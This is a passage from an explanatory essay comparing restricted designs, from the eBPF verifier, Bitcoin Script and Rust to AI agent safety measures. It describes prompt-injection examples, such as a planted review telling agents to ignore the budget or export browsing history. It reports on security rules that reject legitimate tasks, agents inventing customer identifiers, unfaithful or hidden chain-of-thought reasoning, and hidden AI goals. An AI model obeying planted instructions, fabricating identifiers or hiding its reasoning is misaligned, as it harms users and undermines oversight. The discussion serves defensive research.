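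The eBPF verifier's error messages are often unhelpful. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 235 rejections and found that 47% returned only a general error code. One message could have as many as nine different causes. The verifier reports where it stopped, which may be far from the line the developer needs to fix.

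Despite these problems, developers kept finding new uses for eBPF, and kernel maintainers loosened its limits. Originally a program could have at most 4,096 instructions and no loops, so developers had to write out each repetition separately. *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) explains that the limit is now one million for privileged users, and that Linux 5.3 introduced loops with a fixed maximum number of repetitions. Other users are still limited to 4,096 instructions.

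Loops still take a lot of computation to check. According to eBPF Docs, a loop of 20 instructions with a few branches that runs up to 100 times uses a few thousand instructions of the verifier's limit. *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) describes work on checking ordinary loops without stepping through every repetition.

Each improvement makes the verifier more complicated, and *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) points out that a logical error in the verifier can let an unsafe program into the kernel. The verifier is large, and developers change it in every kernel release, which makes such errors harder to avoid. The changes also create work for users who support several versions of Linux. Trail of Bits gives the example of osquery, a monitoring tool whose developers avoid newer features, including loops, so that even the earliest verifiers will accept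 their programs.

### Bitcoin Script and Ethereum

Bitcoin, a digital currency launched in 2009, attaches a short program to each payment. The program sets the conditions for spending the money, such as providing a particular digital signature. Thousands of computers run these programs to check the currency's records, and a program that never stopped would stall them all. Bitcoin's programming language, Script, therefore has no loops.

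In 2013 the programmer Vitalik Buterin proposed a more expressive alternative, Ethereum. In his white paper, he acknowledged that people could work around Script's lack of loops by repeating code, but argued that this wasted space. He also wrote that a Script program could release or withhold a whole payment, but not release part of it. Nor could it store information between the stages of an agreement or read most of the information in Bitcoin's records.

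Buterin's example was a contract that protects one party against changes in bitcoin's price. Two people each deposit bitcoins worth $1,000. After 30 days, one receives bitcoins worth $1,000 at the new price, and the other gets the rest. Script could not divide the money this way, so the two people would have had to trust somebody else to do it.

Ethereum launched in 2015 with a language that has loops and can store information. To keep programs from running forever, it charges a fee for every step and stops any program that can no longer pay. This limits how long a program can run without limiting what its author can write, but it does not show that the program does what the author intended.

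An attack in 2016 made the difference clear. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum and had raised about $150 million. When an investor withdrew money, the program sent the payment before it updated the investor's balance. An attacker wrote a program that responded to each payment by immediately requesting another, while the balance still showed the full amount. In June the attacker moved about 3.6 million units of Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $50 million, out of the main fund. Ethereum's fees ensured that each of these programs eventually stopped, as designed, but did not prevent the attack.

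In July, most of the network adopted a change to Ethereum's records that let investors recover their money. A minority objected to changing the records and continued with the old version, now called Ethereum Classic. Script would have prevented the theft only because it could not have expressed a fund like the DAO at all.

After the loss, most developers who wanted to build lending services, exchanges and other applications still chose Ethereum or other general-purpose platforms rather than restricted languages. But Bitcoin's total market value stayed above Ethereum's from 2015 through 2025, so its restricted language, Script, did not stop people from wanting the currency. Most holders only want to keep and send bitcoins, and Script is expressive enough for that.

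### Rust in Android

Programs written in C or C++ can read or write memory they shouldn't, for example by writing past the end of a list or using memory after freeing it. Attackers can sometimes exploit these mistakes to take over a phone or computer.

Rust is a language designed to prevent these errors. Each piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner no longer needs it. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but not for longer than it exists. While one part is changing the data, no other part may use it. The compiler rejects code that might break these rules, including some code that would be safe. Unlike Script, Rust can express any computation, and it mainly restricts how programs handle memory.

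Google introduced Rust into Android as an alternative to C and C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. The number of memory-error vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025).

Vander Stoep, who works at Google, also compared how the company's engineers develop code in Rust and in C++:

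| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Medium and large changes that engineers later had to undo | About a quarter as many |
| Revisions before a change of similar size was accepted | About 20% fewer |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |

These figures suggest that Rust's restrictions save time by catching mistakes early. The comparison covers changes of similar size, and many of the same engineers work in both languages. But nobody assigned projects to languages at random, so Google's teams may have chosen Rust for code that was easier to get right. The figures also leave out the time engineers spent learning Rust.

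Vander Stoep estimates that Rust code has over 1,000 times fewer memory vulnerabilities per line than C and C++. The estimate is based on a single vulnerability, which Google found before release, in about 5 million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in C and C++. People have had much longer to find errors in the older code, so the true difference may be smaller. But even if Rust had 100 times as many vulnerabilities as Google has found, its rate would still be 50 times lower.

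Rust also has an official way around its restrictions. Inside a block marked "unsafe", a programmer can do several things that the compiler cannot check, though most of its other checks still apply. An operating system needs this to control hardware and to work with code in other languages, so Vander Stoep says that banning it would not work. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. If those 200,000 lines were as error-prone as C and C++, they would contain about 200 vulnerabilities, but Google has found only one. Vander Stoep suggests that one reason for the low number is the extra attention reviewers give these blocks.

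The known failures occurred in unsafe code. One was the vulnerability that Google caught before release. Another was in the Linux kernel's Rust version of Android's Binder driver, where an unsafe operation acted on a list that two parts of the program could change at once, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025). Kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (gregkh, 2025) said it was the first officially numbered vulnerability in the kernel's Rust code and could only cause a crash. The kernel's developers numbered 159 vulnerabilities in its C code the same day, but the kernel contains far more C than Rust, so these counts cannot be used to compare the languages.

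### Four conditions of survival

These cases differ in who sets the restriction, whether users can bypass it, what has to keep changing, and who loses when something goes wrong.

| | Who sets the restriction | Can users bypass it? | What has to keep changing | Who bears the loss from an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Tool vendors and the system's builders | Yes, by writing ordinary code or doing the work by hand | The expert knowledge itself | Usually the company using the system |
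| eBPF | Kernel developers | Only with enough privileges to load other kernel code | The verifier, as Linux and its uses change | Everyone who relies on the machine |
| Bitcoin Script | The people who develop and run Bitcoin | Not within Bitcoin | Very little | People who hold bitcoins |
| Rust in Android | Rust's designers, with Google choosing where to use it | Yes, in marked blocks | Android's code, but rarely the rules about memory | Android's users and Google |

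**Who sets the restriction.** Kernel developers can insist on a verifier because they control access to the kernel, which other developers want. Likewise, anyone who wants to spend bitcoins has to use Script, and Google can decide which languages its engineers use. Expert-system vendors had no such power over their customers, and Mary Kay's team, for example, could stop using its program at any time.

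**Whether users can bypass it.** A small, clearly marked bypass may help a restricted language survive, as in Rust. Programmers can use Rust for a whole project even when a small part of it breaks the rules, and reviewers know which part to check most carefully. XCON's bypass was less orderly. A reader who describes helping to move XCON into regular use at DEC says in a comment on Software Memories that its hardest parts ended up in complicated Lisp code outside the rules. This is one person's memory of events decades earlier, but it resembles what happened to NIKL's users.

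Bitcoin's users can also go outside its restrictions. Some deposit bitcoins with a company and receive tokens that they can use in Ethereum programs. They then depend on that company and on those programs, neither of which Script restricts.

The clearest difference between expert systems and the three languages is what their maintainers have to keep up to date. XCON's knowledge base described DEC's products, so its maintainers needed to know about each new disk drive. Android's programs also change constantly, but writing past the end of a list is an error whatever a program is for, so Rust's designers do not need to know what Google's next phone will do.

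eBPF is somewhere in between. The aim of not crashing the kernel stays the same, but the verifier has to keep up with new kernel features and new uses. Nurminen and colleagues make a related point about expert systems: if the domain shifts slightly, for instance because of a new technology, a narrow system may no longer cover the problems its users have.

Restrictions are easier to justify when one person's mistake can hurt many others. A bad eBPF program can crash a machine that other people are using, so the kernel's developers have a reason to make each programmer do extra work. A Script program that never ended would have affected the whole Bitcoin network. Google pays both to write Android's code and to fix its vulnerabilities, so it can weigh one cost against the other.

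Mary Kay's rules prevented packaging mistakes, but their restricted form protected no one outside the company, and no outsider had a reason to insist that the team keep using them.

Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since the three languages were chosen partly because they lasted. The expert systems that survived provide a limited check. MATIAS met most of the conditions. The bank and the state set the rules, much of the knowledge was already in official documents, and the bank had money at stake in each loan. Nokia's program for configuring telephone exchanges also had a clear owner and a catalogue of approved parts, and engineers used it for several hundred deliveries. Nokia stopped using it in about 1997, when its business in fixed telephone exchanges shrank.

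## AI agents limited to a program fixed in advance

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a user's goal by taking actions, such as searching a website or paying a bill. Some designers restrict agents much as Linux restricts eBPF programs. A fixed-program agent writes its whole program of actions before it reads any untrusted data and cannot add actions afterwards. People or software can therefore inspect every action the agent might take before it takes any.

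The main reason for this restriction is prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read. Language models receive instructions and data in the same form, so a model may follow a sentence on a web page as if its user had written it. Agents often read strangers' reviews, comments and advertisements on websites while logged in to their users' accounts.

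### One shopping task, two agents

Most web agents choose one step at a time, an approach known as ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"). Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that web agents should write their programs first unless a task really requires them to improvise. One of their examples is a user who wants the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200 in a shopping cart. A step-by-step agent might do the following:

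1. Read the shop's home page and decide to search for headphones.
2. Read the results and decide to open a product page.
3. Read the product page, including its reviews, and decide what to do next.
4. Continue until there is a suitable pair in the cart.

Suppose someone reviewing a $2,000 pair writes that AI agents should ignore the budget and buy it. The model reads this at step 3, just before it chooses an action, and may comply. The reviewer could also ask for something unrelated to shopping, such as opening the settings page and exporting the user's browsing history.

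In a fixed-program agent, the model sees only the user's request and a description of the functions that the shop offers. It might write this:

```
results    = search("noise cancelling headphones")
affordable = items in results with price under 200
best       = item in affordable with the highest rating
add_to_cart(best)
```

An interpreter that contains no language model then runs the program. The $2,000 pair fails the price test whatever its reviews contain. Reviews also cannot make the agent export the browsing history, because the program has no instruction for that.

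Even when an agent's program is fixed in advance, an attacker can still influence the data it uses. Fake five-star ratings could change which product ranks best, although they could fool a human shopper too. The risk is greater when the program needs a language model to interpret text, such as a product description that says how many slots a memory-card dock has. The program sends the text to a quarantined model, which has no access to tools and must answer in a set form, such as a number or a yes or no. Text planted by an attacker could make this model return the wrong number. If the program buys an item only when its reviews are mostly positive, planted text could also determine whether it makes the purchase.

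The damage is limited to actions already in the program, but these can be important. In another example from Piet and colleagues, an agent approves a software change if a quarantined model judges it valid. An attacker who deceives the quarantined model gets a bad change approved without the agent departing from its program.

### How many web tasks fit the design

Piet and colleagues estimated how often agents need to improvise by sorting the 860 tasks in WebArena, a test set of simulated websites including a shop, a forum and a map. They judged that a program written in advance could carry out every task. For 699 tasks (81%), the program would need no language model while it ran. The other 161 (19%) would need a quarantined model to interpret text. These included 21 of the 23 encyclopedia tasks, but only 19 of the 204 tasks on GitLab, a site for managing software projects.

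These percentages come from six annotators, who judged whether someone could write a suitable program for each task using only the user's request and a description of the website's functions. One annotator labelled each site's tasks, then the whole group reviewed the labels together and settled disagreements. The annotators didn't run an agent on the tasks, so the percentages don't show how often a model would write a correct program.

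The annotators also assumed that every website had a complete, trusted interface with typed functions, which specify what kind of data they accept and return. A program can rely on a function such as `add_to_cart` because its effect is known in advance, whereas clicking the same point on the screen might open a product on one page and delete something on another.

Most websites have no such interface. The real interface of WebArena's forum has 16 functions and supports only 33% of the forum's 129 tasks. GitLab's has hundreds of functions, but some tasks still require using the ordinary web pages. Piet and colleagues therefore treat their result as an upper bound and regard missing interfaces as the main obstacle.

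Developers can build their own interface to a website by writing functions that operate its pages automatically. These functions may stop working when the site changes its layout. If a language model helps write them, text planted on the site may lead it to put something harmful into a function that later programs will rely on. Someone therefore has to check the functions before an agent uses them.

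### When the plan has to change

Results on harder tasks are much less favourable. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life. Each task requires the agent to change its plan along the way and includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. CaMeL, a well-known fixed-program system, was tested with four language models and completed no tasks with any of them. Without any defence, the three commercial models completed between 52% and 60%. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but this means little because CaMeL also completed none of its tasks.

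The two results are compatible because the tasks and standards differ. Li and colleagues chose tasks because they need replanning, so their 0% doesn't show how often everyday tasks need it. By their count, only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the most widely used test of this kind, do. Piet and colleagues asked whether a suitable program could exist, while Li and colleagues ran the programs that CaMeL wrote. A request to log in, for example, is predictable, so a better program might check whether the user is logged in and act accordingly.

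Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) show that programs with many such checks can work even on an ordinary computer screen. Their planner writes instructions to look at the screen, test a prediction about it (for example, that a cookie notice is visible), and then act. The average plan has about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for the AgentDojo tasks. About half of a typical plan is fallbacks that never run.

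With this method, an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts on 35 of 60 tasks, compared with 11 without it. However, the restriction still lowered the success rate. Of 109 tasks that an unrestricted agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the fixed-program version completed 57% in at least one of five attempts, but only 28% on the first attempt. The 28% figure is closer to what a user would experience, because a user can't always tell which attempt worked or undo the effects of the others.

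A program written in advance can't do some tasks. If a user asks an agent to read their email and do everything the messages request, the messages determine which actions are needed. An agent that refuses to take new actions based on untrusted text can't do this task, however good its planner is.

### Why SPA rejected legitimate tasks

An agent limited to a fixed program can still pay the wrong person. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and remember its details, then on Tuesday to pay it. If an attacker has put their own account number on the invoice, the agent will follow the user's instructions exactly and send the money to the attacker.

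SPA, the system that Girrens and Wang built, tries to prevent this with information-flow rules. It gives every value two labels. The confidentiality label, C, records how sensitive the value is, and the integrity label, I, records how far the system trusts its source. A value may pass from a source *s* to a destination *d* only if

C(*s*) ≤ C(*d*) and I(*d*) ≤ I(*s*)

The first condition stops sensitive data, such as a medical record, from going somewhere less protected, such as a public forum. The second stops untrusted data from going to a function that requires trusted data, such as one that sends money.

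When a step combines several values, the result takes the highest confidentiality and lowest integrity among them, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. If an untrusted value determines whether a step runs, SPA treats that step as untrusted. It checks the complete plan before running anything and rejects the whole plan if a function would receive data that breaks the rules.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, which simulate office work, messaging, travel booking and banking. They also created a second version, AgentDojo-MQ, by splitting each task into several requests, as in the invoice example.

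| Test | Utility without the rules | Utility with the rules | Successful attacks without the rules | Successful attacks with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The rules cut SPA's utility by more than two-fifths in both versions. About 53% of AgentDojo runs ended with SPA rejecting the plan, usually because the plan passed one tool's untrusted output to another tool that required trusted input. Paying a genuine invoice involves the same data flow as paying a forged one, and SPA's rules check where the account number came from but can't determine whether it is correct.

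SPA's treatment of outside data as untrusted is a fail-safe default of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, but SPA has no way to establish that a particular value can be trusted. Girrens and Wang suggest adding explicit checks that could raise a value's integrity. For example, the user might confirm the account number, or the program might compare it with a list of known suppliers. They also suggest labelling parts of a value separately and setting different requirements for each input to a function. An email function might then accept untrusted text in the body of a message but require a trusted recipient. They have not measured how much utility these changes would recover.

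The rules brought little measured benefit in return. Without them, only 4 of 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, all in a single banking task. Three caused unauthorised payments and one changed a password. AgentDojo-MQ even counted two attacks as successful when SPA had rejected the plan. But the benchmark attacks mostly planted instructions, which a fixed program already resists, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that they barely tested attacks stored in memory until a later request. An attacker who replaces an account number doesn't need to plant instructions, so the rules may be more valuable than they appear in these results.

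The 53.0% also does not show how much fixing the program in advance reduced performance, because Girrens and Wang did not test a step-by-step agent with the same model. Their planner was a small model, gpt-5.4-nano, and many plans failed for reasons unrelated to the rules. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss of utility on AgentDojo as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

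### The "verifier tax"

Another option is to let an agent choose each step as it goes but have a verifier check each action before it happens. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer. The agents had to follow written policies, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing an order. In the retail tests with one model, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the actions that broke the policies. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without breaking a policy.

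It would be easy to conclude that the verifier prevented agents from finishing their work. The study's own comparison with agents that had no verifier does not support this:

| Model and setting | Tasks completed, no verifier | Tasks completed, with verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
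| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The agents almost never completed tasks safely, even without the verifier. With it, they succeeded about as often overall and may have succeeded safely slightly more often. The clearest drawback was extra computation, because agents with verifiers processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

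The most common violation was making up identifiers. In one conversation without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. Sah and colleagues found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations.

The 94.1% figure is puzzling because Sah and colleagues' later audit found a violation in almost every retail task that GPT-OSS-20B completed. Few violations should have remained if the verifier had caught nearly all of them. One likely reason is that the verifier was a language model reading the conversation, and Sah and colleagues say that such verifiers have trouble determining where an identifier came from. It was therefore not sound in the way an eBPF verifier is supposed to be. The system also accepted an agent's last proposal after three rejections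 in a row, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the conversations with a verifier, so it explains little of the discrepancy.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, rates the certainty of the verifier-tax finding "Very Low", its lowest rating. The finding rests on one study and one benchmark, nobody has replicated it, and the headline figures have no confidence intervals. The review still says the finding shows that enforcement reduces safe success, but the comparison above does not show this. The models tested were small, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, so larger ones might recover better when a verifier blocks an action.

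Checking an agent's actions does not always reduce its utility. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes simpler checks, short pieces of ordinary code that examined the proposed inputs and the state of the database before each action. They improved both safety and task success on one benchmark, because they stopped agents from making changes that would have left the task impossible to complete.

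Neither study tested fixed-program agents, but invented identifiers could be a problem for them too. SPA gives values that the planner writes into a program the same trust as the user's request, so a customer's name that the planner made up would count as trusted. SPA's rules are designed to stop outsiders from misusing the agent and offer little protection against the planner's own mistakes.

### What better planners can and cannot fix

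A fixed program can respond only to conditions its writer anticipated, and this is its closest similarity to the closed-world problem. Piet and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for "furnture". The program might search for the misspelled word, find nothing and stop. If it then told the user that the shop had no furniture, it would be treating a failed search as proof that none exists, as a closed-world database does. A step-by-step agent would probably notice the empty result and try another search.

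Better planners should make this kind of failure less common. A good program would correct the spelling, try a broader search if the first found nothing, and report that the search had failed, not that the shop had no furniture. When Foerster and colleagues compared nine planners on 17 tasks, the best, GPT-5, solved 12, and weaker planners often failed because they left out fallbacks. On a larger set of tasks, changing the model that read the screen made little difference. All nine planners date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better. But even a very good planner will not write programs that cover every case, especially on a website it has never seen.

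Missing interfaces resemble MYCIN's closed vocabulary more closely. If a website has no function for cancelling an order, even a better planner can't write a program that calls one. Girrens and Wang found a related problem when they hid the available tools from SPA's planner to protect it from malicious tool descriptions. The planner worked with descriptions of the tools the task seemed to need, and SPA then tried to match these to real tools. The matching failed in about 75% of runs, and utility fell to 14.1% even without the information-flow rules. Better models might match more tools, but someone still has to provide a tool for each action and keep it working.

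A better planner would not recover most of the usefulness lost to SPA's rules either. It might sometimes find a plan that gets the same information from a trusted source. But if the invoice is the only source of the account number, every plan that pays the invoice breaks the rules, and the agent can pay it only if the rules change or there is a way to confirm the number.

Many failures of fixed-program agents produce a signal, such as an error from a function or an unexpectedly empty result, whereas MYCIN gave no warning when it recommended only an antibiotic for cholera. Piet and colleagues suggest three safe responses to such a signal. The agent can stop and report the problem, write a new program using only the error code and further instructions from the user, or, if the user agrees, switch to choosing one step at a time with reduced powers, such as reading pages but not changing anything.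 But a program based on a misreading of the request may buy the wrong headphones without producing an error.

Letting an agent change its plan can make it more useful but somewhat less secure. Li and colleagues also tested DRIFT, a system that plans in advance but can approve some departures from the plan as it runs. With the three commercial models, DRIFT completed 30% to 37% of the tasks, none of which CaMeL had completed, and 0.8% to 3.1% of attacks succeeded. With no defence, the same models completed more than half of the tasks, but 12% to 38% of attacks succeeded.

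## Models limited in how they reason or whether they act

In a fixed-program agent, the software around the language model limits what the agent can do. The model itself is unchanged, and is usually a network of billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Other proposals restrict the model's internal connections, the form of its reasoning, or its ability to act.

### Removing most of a network's connections

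A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each neuron influences others. In an ordinary, or *dense*, language model, almost every weight is nonzero, so a neuron can contribute to many unrelated tasks.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models at OpenAI with most weights set to zero. After each training update, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

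The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, the team looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only a task's circuit severely harmed performance on that task.

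One circuit closes strings. A Python string that opens with a single quotation mark must end with a single one, and likewise for double marks. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections, and works in two steps:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier in the text) uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, so the model writes the matching mark.

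Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two brackets among 10 tokens (the words and fragments that a model reads and writes) average 0.2, but two among 40 average only 0.05, which is less than one bracket among 10. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

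The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also found it hard to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Understanding the circuits takes labour too. The team spent roughly one researcher-day on each of three circuits, which it chose because they looked simple. At that rate, one person would need about 40 years to explain 10,000 behaviours. Such a model learns its knowledge in training, so engineers don't have to write it by hand as XCON's did, but people still have to interpret it. Automation may help. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a procedure for explaining single weights, which worked for a substantial fraction of the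 nonzero weights in sparse models but not for weights in dense models.

A more efficient option is to use a sparse model to study a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translated between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, it became much more likely to write the wrong mark. A second test, on colons, had a weaker effect. With this approach, a developer could keep using the dense model, but that model would be unrestricted, and the safety case would depend on how faithfully the sparse model imitated it.

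### Predictions that pass through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* predicts from a layer of named features. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the term in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One of their models graded arthritis from knee x-rays. It first estimated features such as bone spurs, then worked out the grade from those estimates alone. A doctor who saw that the model had wrongly reported a bone spur could correct that estimate and get a new grade. The model was about as accurate as an unrestricted one.

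This requires someone to choose the concepts and label thousands of examples with them. The model also has a closed vocabulary, like MYCIN's. If a rare disease causes a feature that nobody named, the model has no proper way to use that feature.

In February 2026, the San Francisco start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a general language model with 8 billion weights that applies a similar idea. Its predictions draw on about 33,000 named concepts from the training data, about 100,000 more that the model learned on its own, and a remainder that fits neither group. Other AI models did much of the labelling, which avoids part of the old bottleneck.

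The company reports that concepts supply over 84% of what goes into each token Steerling-8B predicts. The rest bypasses the concepts by design, much as Rust's unsafe blocks bypass some of the compiler's checks, except that reviewers can't read what passes through. The company also reports that the model has about 90% of the capability of existing models while using less training data. It loses far less capability than weight-sparse models do, but it is also much less restricted.

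Even without a bypass, a concept's label may be misleading. The model outputs each concept as a number, which can also encode other information. For example, an x-ray model might learn to output 0.61 instead of 0.60 for bone spurs when the patient is old, and the doctor would see nothing wrong.

### Reasoning in readable text

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, lets a person or a monitoring program look for signs of trouble.

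Text carries much less information than a model's internal states. To produce each token, a model passes long lists of numbers through a fixed series of layers and picks a single token at the top. The next round starts at the bottom layer with that token. Later rounds can look up some of the earlier intermediate results, but results from the top layer reach the bottom layer only as a written token. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, one token conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. An internal state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. Models do not use all of that capacity, so the real difference is smaller.

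In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta had GPT-2, a small and old model, reason without writing text by feeding its top layer's internal state straight back in as the next input. On logic puzzles that required searching through many possible paths, the model solved 97.0% with internal reasoning, against 77.5% with written reasoning, and generated less than a third as many tokens. An internal state can keep several possible next steps open, whereas a written step usually commits the model to one. But on school mathematics problems, internal reasoning did worse, at 34.1% against 42.9%. The effect of requiring written reasoning therefore depends on the task, and these figures may not hold for large models.

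A model can also come to rely less on text without such a design change. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One of these properties is that models need to write down their working. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models it had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

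These times measure how hard the problems are, not how long the model took. The test also shows what a model can do without text, which differs from what it does in ordinary use. But anyone monitoring the chain of thought can no longer assume that a model's reasoning about a problem this hard will appear there.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) finds that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training are also better at reasoning without written steps, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability. It also finds that later stages of training can give a model more control over what its chain of thought contains. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had found little such control in leading models and treated this as reassuring.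 The November paper concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent, although it calls its two measures imperfect.

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text may leave out something that affected its answer. When a user typed WHY, MYCIN printed the rule it was applying, but a chain of thought has no such fixed connection to the computation behind it. In a 2025 test at Anthropic, researchers gave models hints to the answers of multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

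### Scientist AI

The third kind of restriction concerns action. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes two early designs for a system that only answers questions. In the first, the system chooses from a fixed list of answers. A list of 1,000 answers limits each reply to about 10 bits, which leaves little room for manipulation, but the system can't report anything not on the list. In the second, the system can give any answer but is rewarded only when nobody reads it, so influencing a reader can't increase its reward.

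Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made a more ambitious proposal, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that an AI system is dangerous as an agent only if it has intelligence, the ability to act, and goals of its own. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with very little ability to act and no goals.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe three stages:

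1. Software turns raw text into statements and separates what somebody claimed from what is true. If a web page says that a drug is safe, the software records that the page says so.
2. A model called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability that any statement is true, given all the recorded ones. It has to treat "the drug is safe" as one possible explanation of why people wrote that it was.
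3. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail asks the Predictor how likely the release is to cause specified harms. If the risk is too high, the system gives no answer.

The guardrail can also check other programs. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch, the Predictor estimates the consequences, and separate code permits the installation only if the estimates fall within set limits.

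The main safety claim depends on how the Predictor learns. Training never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers, a condition that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. If developers instead rewarded a system for each bank failure it correctly predicted, the system could earn rewards by causing failures, because publishing such a prediction can start a run on the bank. The Predictor learns only from a fixed set of data, which its answers cannot change.

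The 2026 paper turns this into a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors can be grouped by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, before training has favoured some over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

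Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many false answers that fit together. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training favours harm. Both claims rest on argument rather than measurement. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the team has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

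The bound applies only to hidden goals, so an honest Predictor can still be wrong. If its data contain too little about a hazard, it may give a low probability of harm and the guardrail may approve the action, much as the hypothetical drug checker approved a combination that nobody had studied. A well-calibrated Predictor should do better than a closed-world database because it can report uncertainty, but somebody still has to decide how much uncertainty should stop an action.

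The first stage is also unfinished. The 2026 paper lists what the software must do with raw text but gives no complete algorithm for this, and the rest of the design depends on this stage.

LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This conclusion comes from the mathematical argument and covers only the quality of predictions. A user who wants a patch installed still needs a person or another program to install it, and a withheld answer doesn't help the person who asked. Nobody has measured how much these limits reduce the system's usefulness.

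### What LawZero has built so far, and who can undo it

LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes its immediate goal as a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. The 2025 proposal included this guardrail as a first step, to be built by adapting an existing model. It would lack the stronger guarantees of the full design because the adapted model would have learned by imitating people and pleasing users, which Scientist AI is supposed to avoid.

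Critics question whether predicting and acting are as distinct as the proposal requires. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues say that a chess program has a goal, because it prefers winning to losing, whereas a classifier trained only to match observations does not. A reader replying to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* on LessWrong, a discussion site, points out that someone could train a classifier to rate chess moves. Always playing the top-rated move would then produce a chess player without any change to the model.

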